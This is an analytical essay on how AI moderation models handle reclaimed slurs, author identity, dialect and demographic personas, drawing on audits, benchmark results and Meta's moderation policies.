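With some slurs, the author's identity can determine whether a post is an insult or a joke among friends. Members of a targeted group reclaim a slur by using it themselves without contempt. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie among members but remains an unacceptable way to refer to the group.

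*Policy Over Purpose*, the November 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs, examined how well eight systems and Perspective API tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

### How the audit worked

The test items are 300 posts that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Of these, 146 are from Twitter. Another 141 are from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so those posts have no real poster whose identity could settle what they mean.

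Six to nine members of the targeted community labelled each post. They assumed that the author belonged to the community, then chose among pride, insular reclamation and neither. The audit merged the first two answers into "reclaimed", treated "neither" as derogatory, and took the majority vote. It classified about 59 percent of the posts as reclaimed. Treating "neither" as derogatory is questionable, because in some posts the f-word means cigarettes and the b-word means a dog.

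Four of the systems are moderation models: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four are general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. All eight date from 2024 or earlier.

The general-purpose models received two prompts. With the plain prompt, they had to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory without a definition of either term. The "steered" prompt defined both terms and included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, so the models' task under the plain prompt differed somewhat from the annotators' task. The audit also can't separate the effects of the definitions and the author's identity, because the steered prompt added both.

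Agreement with the majority labels was poor. With the three slurs combined, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, while the best result for the n-word was 0.04. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59 percent of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint, both with the steered prompt, did better. OpenAI's endpoint returns only scores and labels, so another model probably produced the written answers that the paper attributes to it. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

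### When the annotators disagree

According to the audit, all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. Its labels support this only weakly, because the annotators disagreed so much. The first column of figures below shows their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement).

| Slur | Agreement among annotators | Perspective's distance from annotators, in-group author | Perspective's distance from annotators, out-group author |
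|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The models' agreement with the annotators and the annotators' agreement with one another were both highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. If annotators agree about n-word posts no more often than chance, their majority vote is close to random, and even an ideal moderator would get a kappa near zero against it.

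The other two columns are more informative. Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether a moderation model should report each post, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. The distance is the average gap between the share of annotators who said yes and Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the n-word, the distance was three times as large for in-group authors as for out-group authors. Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher, so its scores were much closer to the annotators' answers for out-group authors.

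### Changing the policy

ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, which allowed a cleaner test. The auditors added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the statement lowered scores for derogatory posts too:

| Posts | Change in violation probability, reclaimed | Change in violation probability, derogatory |
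|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the n-word, the model became almost as lenient towards abuse as towards reclaimed speech. The F1 score doesn't show this because leniency raises F1 when most posts are reclaimed. Calling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of $2\times0.59/(1+0.59)\approx0.74$, well above ShieldGemma's improved score.

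The steered prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse. It also changed the models' explanations. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the steered prompt, yet it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory, so the models were repeating the prompt's definitions whichever label they assigned.

### Telling the model who wrote the post

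Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) isolated the author's identity as a variable in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and filled them with eight LGBTQ slurs. Gender-queer annotators called 15.5 percent of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4 percent if the author was an outsider. The definition of harm accounts for part of this gap because nine of its eleven criteria apply only to outsiders.

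Three language models then judged the posts using the same definition. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

| Prompt | Precision, in-group author | Recall, in-group author | Recall, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author not mentioned | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Author's group membership stated | 18% | 92% | 80% |
| Membership stated, with four worked examples | 40% | 78% | 81% |

The model caught many more harmful posts when told that the author was an outsider. Telling it that the author belonged to the group did not reduce false alarms, and more than four in five flagged posts were still harmless. The worked examples helped considerably. With GPT-3.5, they also improved results for in-group authors, but recall for outsiders fell from 80 to 53 percent, so some of the gain probably came from flagging fewer posts by all authors. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may make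 better use of information about the author.

Sometimes a post shows that its author belongs to the group, for example through a phrase like "some of us". Dorn and colleagues found 464 such posts. Their precision and recall figures imply that only about 15 were harmful, but GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60 percent of the 464 when the prompt didn't mention the author.

On a real platform, the model may have the author's profile, but not a reliable statement of who the author is. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. For Italian and Spanish, systems could also use the authors' profile texts. Of the 24 runs scored both with and without profiles, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain in F1 was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Two teams blamed profile texts such as "Music lover",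 which contain no information about the slur. Most entries were small fine-tuned models, but a system using Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only 0.01 in Italian and lost 0.01 in Spanish.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer the author's identity first. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge from each post and profile whether the author seemed to be part of the LGBTQ community or in solidarity with it. They trained a model on those judgements and combined it with a slur classifier, but the results were no better than with the classifier alone. Even accurate guesses about the author would often not have shown whether a slur was reclaimed. DeepSeek attributed 430 of the Italian posts to such authors, but only 207 posts in the data contained reclaimed uses, so at least half of the 430 did not.

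### Dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this from human labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

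Evidence on language models as moderators is more limited, and Malik and colleagues' test couldn't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewriting the posts. A test using names or stated ethnicity can't replace one using dialect, because dialect agrees only weakly with other cues for race.

Other studies have examined how models stereotype people who use a dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that language models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. A study by Abdullah and Orji, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), tested how ten downloadable models judged tenants, neighbours and roommates. It used 260 sets of sentences in four varieties of English,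 and included standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin to help separate the effects of race and prestige. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

Orji argues that only dialect can explain the differences, because all four versions of a sentence mean the same thing. But the versions also differ in wording and spelling, so a paraphrase baseline would still be useful. A model that rates someone an unreliable tenant also won't necessarily classify that person's posts as hateful. These studies are a reason to test moderation models for dialect bias, but they don't provide an error rate.

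A content policy has no obvious reason to treat two posts differently if they say the same thing in different dialects, but dialect can help a model understand what a post says. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues pointed out that the n-word ending in "-a" is more commonly reclaimed, while the "-er" form more strongly signals malice. Converting every post to standard spelling before moderation would remove that evidence.

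### Should the same words get the same score?

One position is that the same words should always get the same score, whoever writes them and whichever group they name. FairToT's equal-score instruction applies this principle to the group named. The best argument for ignoring the author is that a platform can enforce the rule without knowing who anyone is, and users gain nothing by lying about their identity.

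The same words can be harmless from a group member and abusive from an outsider. Dorn and colleagues' annotators gave different verdicts on at least roughly two thirds of the posts depending on the author. A system that ignores the author must get one of the two cases wrong for each of these posts, either by removing the group member's post or by leaving up the outsider's.

The contextual position is that moderation decisions should depend on the speaker, the target and the history behind the words, because the harm does. Such decisions would track the harm that a hate speech policy is supposed to prevent. But platforms rarely know who an author is, and anyone can write "proud gay man" in a profile. Guessing identity from posts would produce errors, and Chance and colleagues oppose it because it would support surveillance. Knowing the author's group wouldn't settle every case. Even when their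 annotators assumed an in-group author, they agreed only slightly on which posts a system should report, with an alpha between 0.17 and 0.20.

A policy that accounts for how the author uses the slur can avoid much of this difficulty. Dorn and colleagues found that in-group posts were more likely to be harmful when the author applied the slur to someone else. A person who falsely claims to be gay and uses the f-word about himself does little damage. If he uses it to insult another user, the false claim doesn't make the insult acceptable.

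Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy takes roughly this approach. It allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear, but warns that Meta may remove posts when it isn't. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta wrongly removed despite this exception, including a podcast clip in which a drag queen used a Greek equivalent of the f-word to describe themselves. Only one of the five was in English. Meta restored them all after the Board raised the cases.

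Appeals let authors supply missing context. Meta has introduced a feature for this, but the Oversight Board doesn't know which languages and markets have it. The Board also wants human reviewers to prioritise appeals that rely on a policy exception, and Meta is still assessing whether that is feasible.

### Facebook's 2020 change

The target of a comment is often easier to identify than its author. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that Facebook (now Meta) began to take the targeted group's history into account in 2020. Until then, its systems had treated "White people are stupid" like antisemitic or racist slurs. During the protests that June over George Floyd's killing, the three derogatory terms the systems removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". Civil rights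 groups had complained for years that Facebook disproportionately removed Black users' posts, particularly those describing discrimination.

Facebook's engineers then lowered the priority of contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, so its algorithms no longer deleted them automatically. This reduced deletions by about 10,000 posts a day. The comments still counted as hate speech, and users could still report them.

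The written rule thus covered all these groups, but automatic enforcement treated them differently. A swapped-copy test that replaced "women" with "men" could have found a large demographic effect that the public policy didn't explain. The difference was deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for directing automatic removal at the most harmful speech first. But Facebook had to decide which groups needed the most protection, and users couldn't have learned of that decision from the rules alone.

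Meta's current policy protects people on the basis of race, sex and national origin. It covers white people, men and Americans, and doesn't rank groups. In one of the five posts in the Oversight Board's decision, a white rapper used the word "cracker". Meta restored the post because it considered the use self-referential, which implies that Meta still counts "cracker" as a slur. The policy doesn't cover which violations automated systems remove first, so it's unclear whether the 2020 priorities still apply.

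Some written moderation rules now treat groups differently. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta began allowing allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation in January 2025. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that a Meta policy director later told an Australian royal commission that month's changes were meant to let users debate subjects including immigration, gender and sexuality.

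### Deciding which cues should count

A flag can show that a cue changes a decision, but the written policy has to say whether it should. Applying Meta's current rules to some simple swaps gives these answers:

| Original | Swapped copy | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | "Muslims are mentally ill" | Yes, the policy allows only the first |
| "Immigrants are stupid" | "Mexicans are stupid" | Yes, immigration status is protected only from the most severe attacks |
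| "White people are stupid" | "Black people are stupid" | No, the policy prohibits both |
| A slur the author clearly uses about themselves | The same slur aimed at another user | Yes, the policy allows only the first |
| A post in standard English | The same post in African American English | The policy doesn't mention dialect and gives no reason for a change |

A model that gave both sentences in the first row the same label would break the policy, even if it looked fair in a test of demographic sensitivity. People can reasonably object to that rule, as the LGBTQ media organisation GLAAD did, but the remedy is to change the policy.

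The policy also needs to cover enforcement priorities like those of 2020. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that comments about men stay up more often than comments about women can't tell whether the platform chose that difference or the model learned it.

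## Giving the moderating model a demographic persona

People from different groups can judge the same post differently, but recruiting reviewers from every group is slow and expensive. Persona prompting is a cheaper substitute, in which a model judges the same message several times, with instructions that assign it a different identity each time. A platform could then escalate the messages on which the decisions differ. This is only useful if the differences between personas resemble those between real groups, and the evidence for that is weak.

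### Answering in character and predicting an answer

Some prompts tell the model to answer as a member of a group. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) began their prompts with "You are … and a data annotator", with an identity in the gap, and asked whether a text contained hate speech.

Other prompts have the model predict someone else's answer. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had the model determine "if the persona would consider the text to be hate speech", although their prompt also told it to embody the persona. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, separated playing a persona from predicting others' answers more clearly. A model playing a woman either rated a comment from a woman's perspective or predicted how men would rate it.

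Neither kind of prompt has the model judge whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A Muslim reviewer is supposed to apply the same policy as every other reviewer, so a persona's view of what is hateful is not the same as a moderation decision. Including a definition of hate speech in the prompt makes the task more like moderation but reduces how much the persona can affect the answer. For example, the template in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) counts any slur or derogatory language as hate speech.

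*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that results depend heavily on how the prompt presents an identity. When told to suppose it was a woman, GPT-3.5 called 54 percent of 500 posts hateful. The share rose to 72 percent when the prompt instead stated that a woman had labelled the post hateful, and fell to 35 percent when it stated that she had labelled it not hateful. The model was largely following the reported label. Across the 23 identities that GPT-3.5 was told to assume, the share ranged from 43 percent (irreligious) to 64 percent (Black or Middle Eastern).

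### Large shifts and high agreement

Later studies seem to contradict each other about how much a persona can change a model's decisions. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, found some of the largest shifts. They gave four small models personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which are not demographic groups, with a description of each type. On 20,620 tweets, Qwen2.5-7B's labels differed between the ENFP and ESFP personas 63 percent of the time.

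This was mostly a difference in strictness. As an ESFP, the model favoured "yes" for every tweet, so the 63 percent is the share for which it favoured "no" as an ENFP. ESFP participants were also the strictest in the team's survey of 293 people, but they called only 67.5 percent of 20 tweets hateful. The choice of tweets also made disagreement likely, because the original annotators had labelled all of them either hateful or offensive.

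Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that models resist steering. They tested 21 personas with a single attribute each, such as "female" or "Muslim", on 500 posts. The table shows how well a model's labels agreed across the personas within a category (Krippendorff's alpha):

| Category | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Medium | Qwen3-32B |
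|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Race | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Religion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Loneliness | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Political view | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The conclusion fits GPT-OSS and, except on politics, Mistral. It doesn't fit Qwen3, whose labels varied almost as much with loneliness as with political views. Some of that variation is probably ordinary instability.

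The study by Civelli and colleagues at the University of Queensland shows both patterns. They had six models take the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey, while adopting each of 200,000 briefly described personas, and kept the 400 most extreme personas for each model. The political labels therefore come from the model's own answers, and some are odd, such as "libertarian-left" for a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

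At least one of the 400 personas changed Llama 3.1 70B's label on 42 percent of 10,000 posts. But an authoritarian-right persona and a libertarian-left one disagreed on only about 9 percent of posts on average, according to the agreement figures in the paper's appendix. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.0 percent without a persona to 78.3 percent with one. The personas mainly affected how strict the model was. It caught 74 percent of hateful posts with authoritarian-right personas and 84 percent with libertarian-left ones, at nearly the same precision.

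### What explains the conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. As with group names, more personas mean more chances for a flip, so the share of posts on which any persona dissents can be high even when two typical personas rarely disagree.

The model also matters a great deal. Piot and Parapar gave three models the same personas and comments, and compared the agreement between personas with the agreement between real groups. These are the results as Cohen's kappa:

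| Groups compared | People | Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.258 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.512 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.209 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.292 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 12-billion-parameter Nemo was steadier than both the smaller Llama and the larger Qwen. Llama's kappa of zero could mean it gave every comment the same label under one of the two religious personas. The human figures are high partly because the team removed all "unsure" labels. The political comparison uses only 96 comments.

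The content being moderated also matters, especially when it is political. When Civelli and colleagues moved from general hate speech to 688 hateful posts about political groups, Llama 70B's average kappa across ideologies fell from 0.84 to 0.41. They also switched to personas from the economic extremes, so the content may not account for the whole drop. With left-wing personas, the model flagged 70 percent of the posts attacking liberals and 63 percent of those attacking right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51 and 76 percent, respectively. The smaller Llama 8B was stricter with left-wing personas, whichever side the post attacked.

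The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) presents these results as evidence of a risk that models will lean towards certain perspectives. But the study shows partisan behaviour in models that had been told to adopt a persona, which doesn't establish that models are partisan without one.

The effect of the prompt's wording depends on the model. In Piot and Parapar's study, asking the models to predict another group's view brought Llama 3.1's labels closer to people's but hardly changed Nemo's.

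More detailed personas may influence a model more. Gajewska and colleagues compared personas from the targeted group with personas from outside it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference in F1 between the two rose from 0.028 with one-line personas to 0.053 with detailed ones. Detail isn't necessary for a large effect, though, because a political label alone divided Mistral Medium's answers.

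### How well personas match real groups

Similar kappas don't show that a model has reproduced a group's judgements. Two personas could disagree with each other on 10 of 100 comments, while two groups of people disagree with each other on 10 different ones. A better test compares a persona's answers with those of real group members on the same text.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gave demographic personas to 23 open-weight models. Their data include 1,500 Reddit comments that 251 people rated from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), as well as ratings of politeness and intimacy. Rating offensiveness is the closest of the three tasks to moderation, but the prompt contained no content policy.

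The team compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that group members actually gave:

$$s=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ is the model's probability of a rating of $k$ or lower and $Q_k$ is the share of people who gave such a rating. A perfect match scores 1. For one comment about abortion laws, two of four women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle rating and one chose "very offensive". As a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 0.84, so it missed the split and scored 0.67.

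Without a persona, all the models matched White annotators better than Black ones when the three tasks were combined. On offensiveness alone, this held for 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions. Adding a persona made the match worse for some groups. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black annotators on offensiveness by 0.074, equivalent to ratings about 0.3 points further away on the five-point scale. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087. Base models, which lack this training, matched every group slightly better on average with a persona, but they started from a poorer match.

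The next table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall average, and how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

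Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the persona invokes a stereotype rather than the group's perspective. The gender results support this, because the models created a difference between women and men that the annotators didn't show. The results for Black and White annotators are more mixed, since the shifts go in the right direction but are about 1.5 times as large as the real differences. They say that ratings rose regardless of the group, but in their results, ratings fell for White people and men.

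The loss of 0.074 also doesn't measure stereotyping alone. If a model already rates comments as too offensive, even an upward shift of the right size moves its ratings further from the group's. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised the offensiveness ratings, the more their match with the group's ratings worsened (a correlation of −0.93).

*The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when it compared five models with annotators who had labelled tweets as sexist or not. A female persona raised GPT-4's agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, but it raised agreement with men almost as much, from 0.325 to 0.360. A male persona raised agreement with men only to 0.336. In three of the five models, the female persona matched men better than the male persona did, so the persona was changing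 the model's general judgement more than it was giving the model a woman's or man's perspective.

Adding more demographic attributes doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that it can lower models' agreement with people. Agreement was already weak without any demographic information, with kappas between 0.100 and 0.276 for five models.

### Personas from the targeted group

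Gajewska and colleagues tested whether a model detects hate better when its persona belongs to the group under attack. They used about 200 machine-written statements for each of six groups. With one-line personas, Gemini had a higher F1 score as a member of the targeted group than as an outsider in all six cases, but it did best with no persona at all:

| Target | Group member | Outsider | No persona |
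|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Mexicans | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| Muslims | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
| Jews | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| Women | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

Both personas made the model miss more hateful statements. Of those about LGBTQ people, it missed 60 percent without a persona, 65 percent with an LGBTQ persona and 75 percent with a straight persona.

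Detailed personas did better. The system wrote each one using Wikipedia material on topics related to the statement. With a detailed persona from the targeted group, Gemini beat the version without a persona for four of the six targets, and its F1 score for women rose to 0.822. But a detailed White persona scored 0.857 on statements about Black people, higher than the Black persona's 0.809, so the background information may have helped more than the persona's identity. Giving the model the same Wikipedia material without a persona would test this.

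Writing a new character for each statement can also predetermine the answer. For a post saying that people born outside the US shouldn't be allowed to live there, the system created a rural Catholic woman who favours stricter border controls. Any difference between her judgement and another persona's would partly reflect opinions the system had invented.

### Disagreement between personas as a flag

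To use persona disagreement as a flag, a platform has the model judge each post under $K$ personas. If $m$ of them lead to removal, the share of persona pairs that disagree is

$$D=\frac{2m(K-m)}{K(K-1)}.$$

If two of eight personas vote for removal, $D$ is 24/56, or 43 percent. $D$ doesn't automatically grow with the number of personas, but it still needs to be compared with a noise floor measured from repeated runs and rewordings of the persona.

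Eight personas require eight extra calls per post, fewer than a test with twenty alternative group names requires. Civelli and colleagues took about 25 to 124 hours to run 400 personas on 10,000 posts with their text models, using one or two high-end GPUs, or about 4 to 19 minutes per persona.

The flag may add little to a check for low confidence. If a persona only makes the model stricter, it changes the labels of posts near the threshold, and the confidence check would find those posts with far fewer model calls. Where scores are available, a platform could subtract each persona's average log-odds over many posts before measuring the spread, so that uniform differences in strictness don't count. However, this would also remove real differences in strictness between groups, and none of these studies tested the adjusted spread as a flag.

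The remaining disagreement between personas could still reflect a stereotype. Judging by the offensiveness ratings, disagreement between male and female personas would often flag posts on which men and women don't differ. Disagreement between Black and White personas is more likely to reflect a real difference, although it exaggerates the size. Nemo's liberal and conservative personas disagreed far more than the people they were meant to represent.

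Human disagreement contains demographic information that a model can learn to use. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, added annotators' demographics to the prompts of three older language models on two datasets. This lowered the AUROC for predicting the annotators' labels in five of six cases. They also trained a classifier that adjusts its prediction for the annotator's demographics mainly when the text alone leaves the prediction uncertain. On one dataset, this raised the AUROC from 71.6 to 75.7 percent, with the largest gains on comments that people disagreed about or for which the text-only classifier's prediction was uncertain. In a separate experiment with a simpler classifier, shuffling the demographics between annotators removed the benefit.

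Even a flag that tracked human disagreement would show only that the decision depends on who is judging, whereas a swapped copy tests whether it depends on the group named in the post. Every persona might agree to remove "The Muslim family downstairs is up to something again" and to keep the version about Christians, so the flag would miss a demographic difference that affects users. And if a platform never assigns personas in normal use, the differences the flag did find would affect none of its users.

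A platform can test both uses on posts that people from several groups have labelled. The first test is whether persona disagreement predicts disagreement between the groups better than low confidence does. The second is whether it predicts which labels change when the group name is swapped. Until persona disagreement passes one of these tests, it is better suited to choosing posts for human review than to replacing the reviewers.
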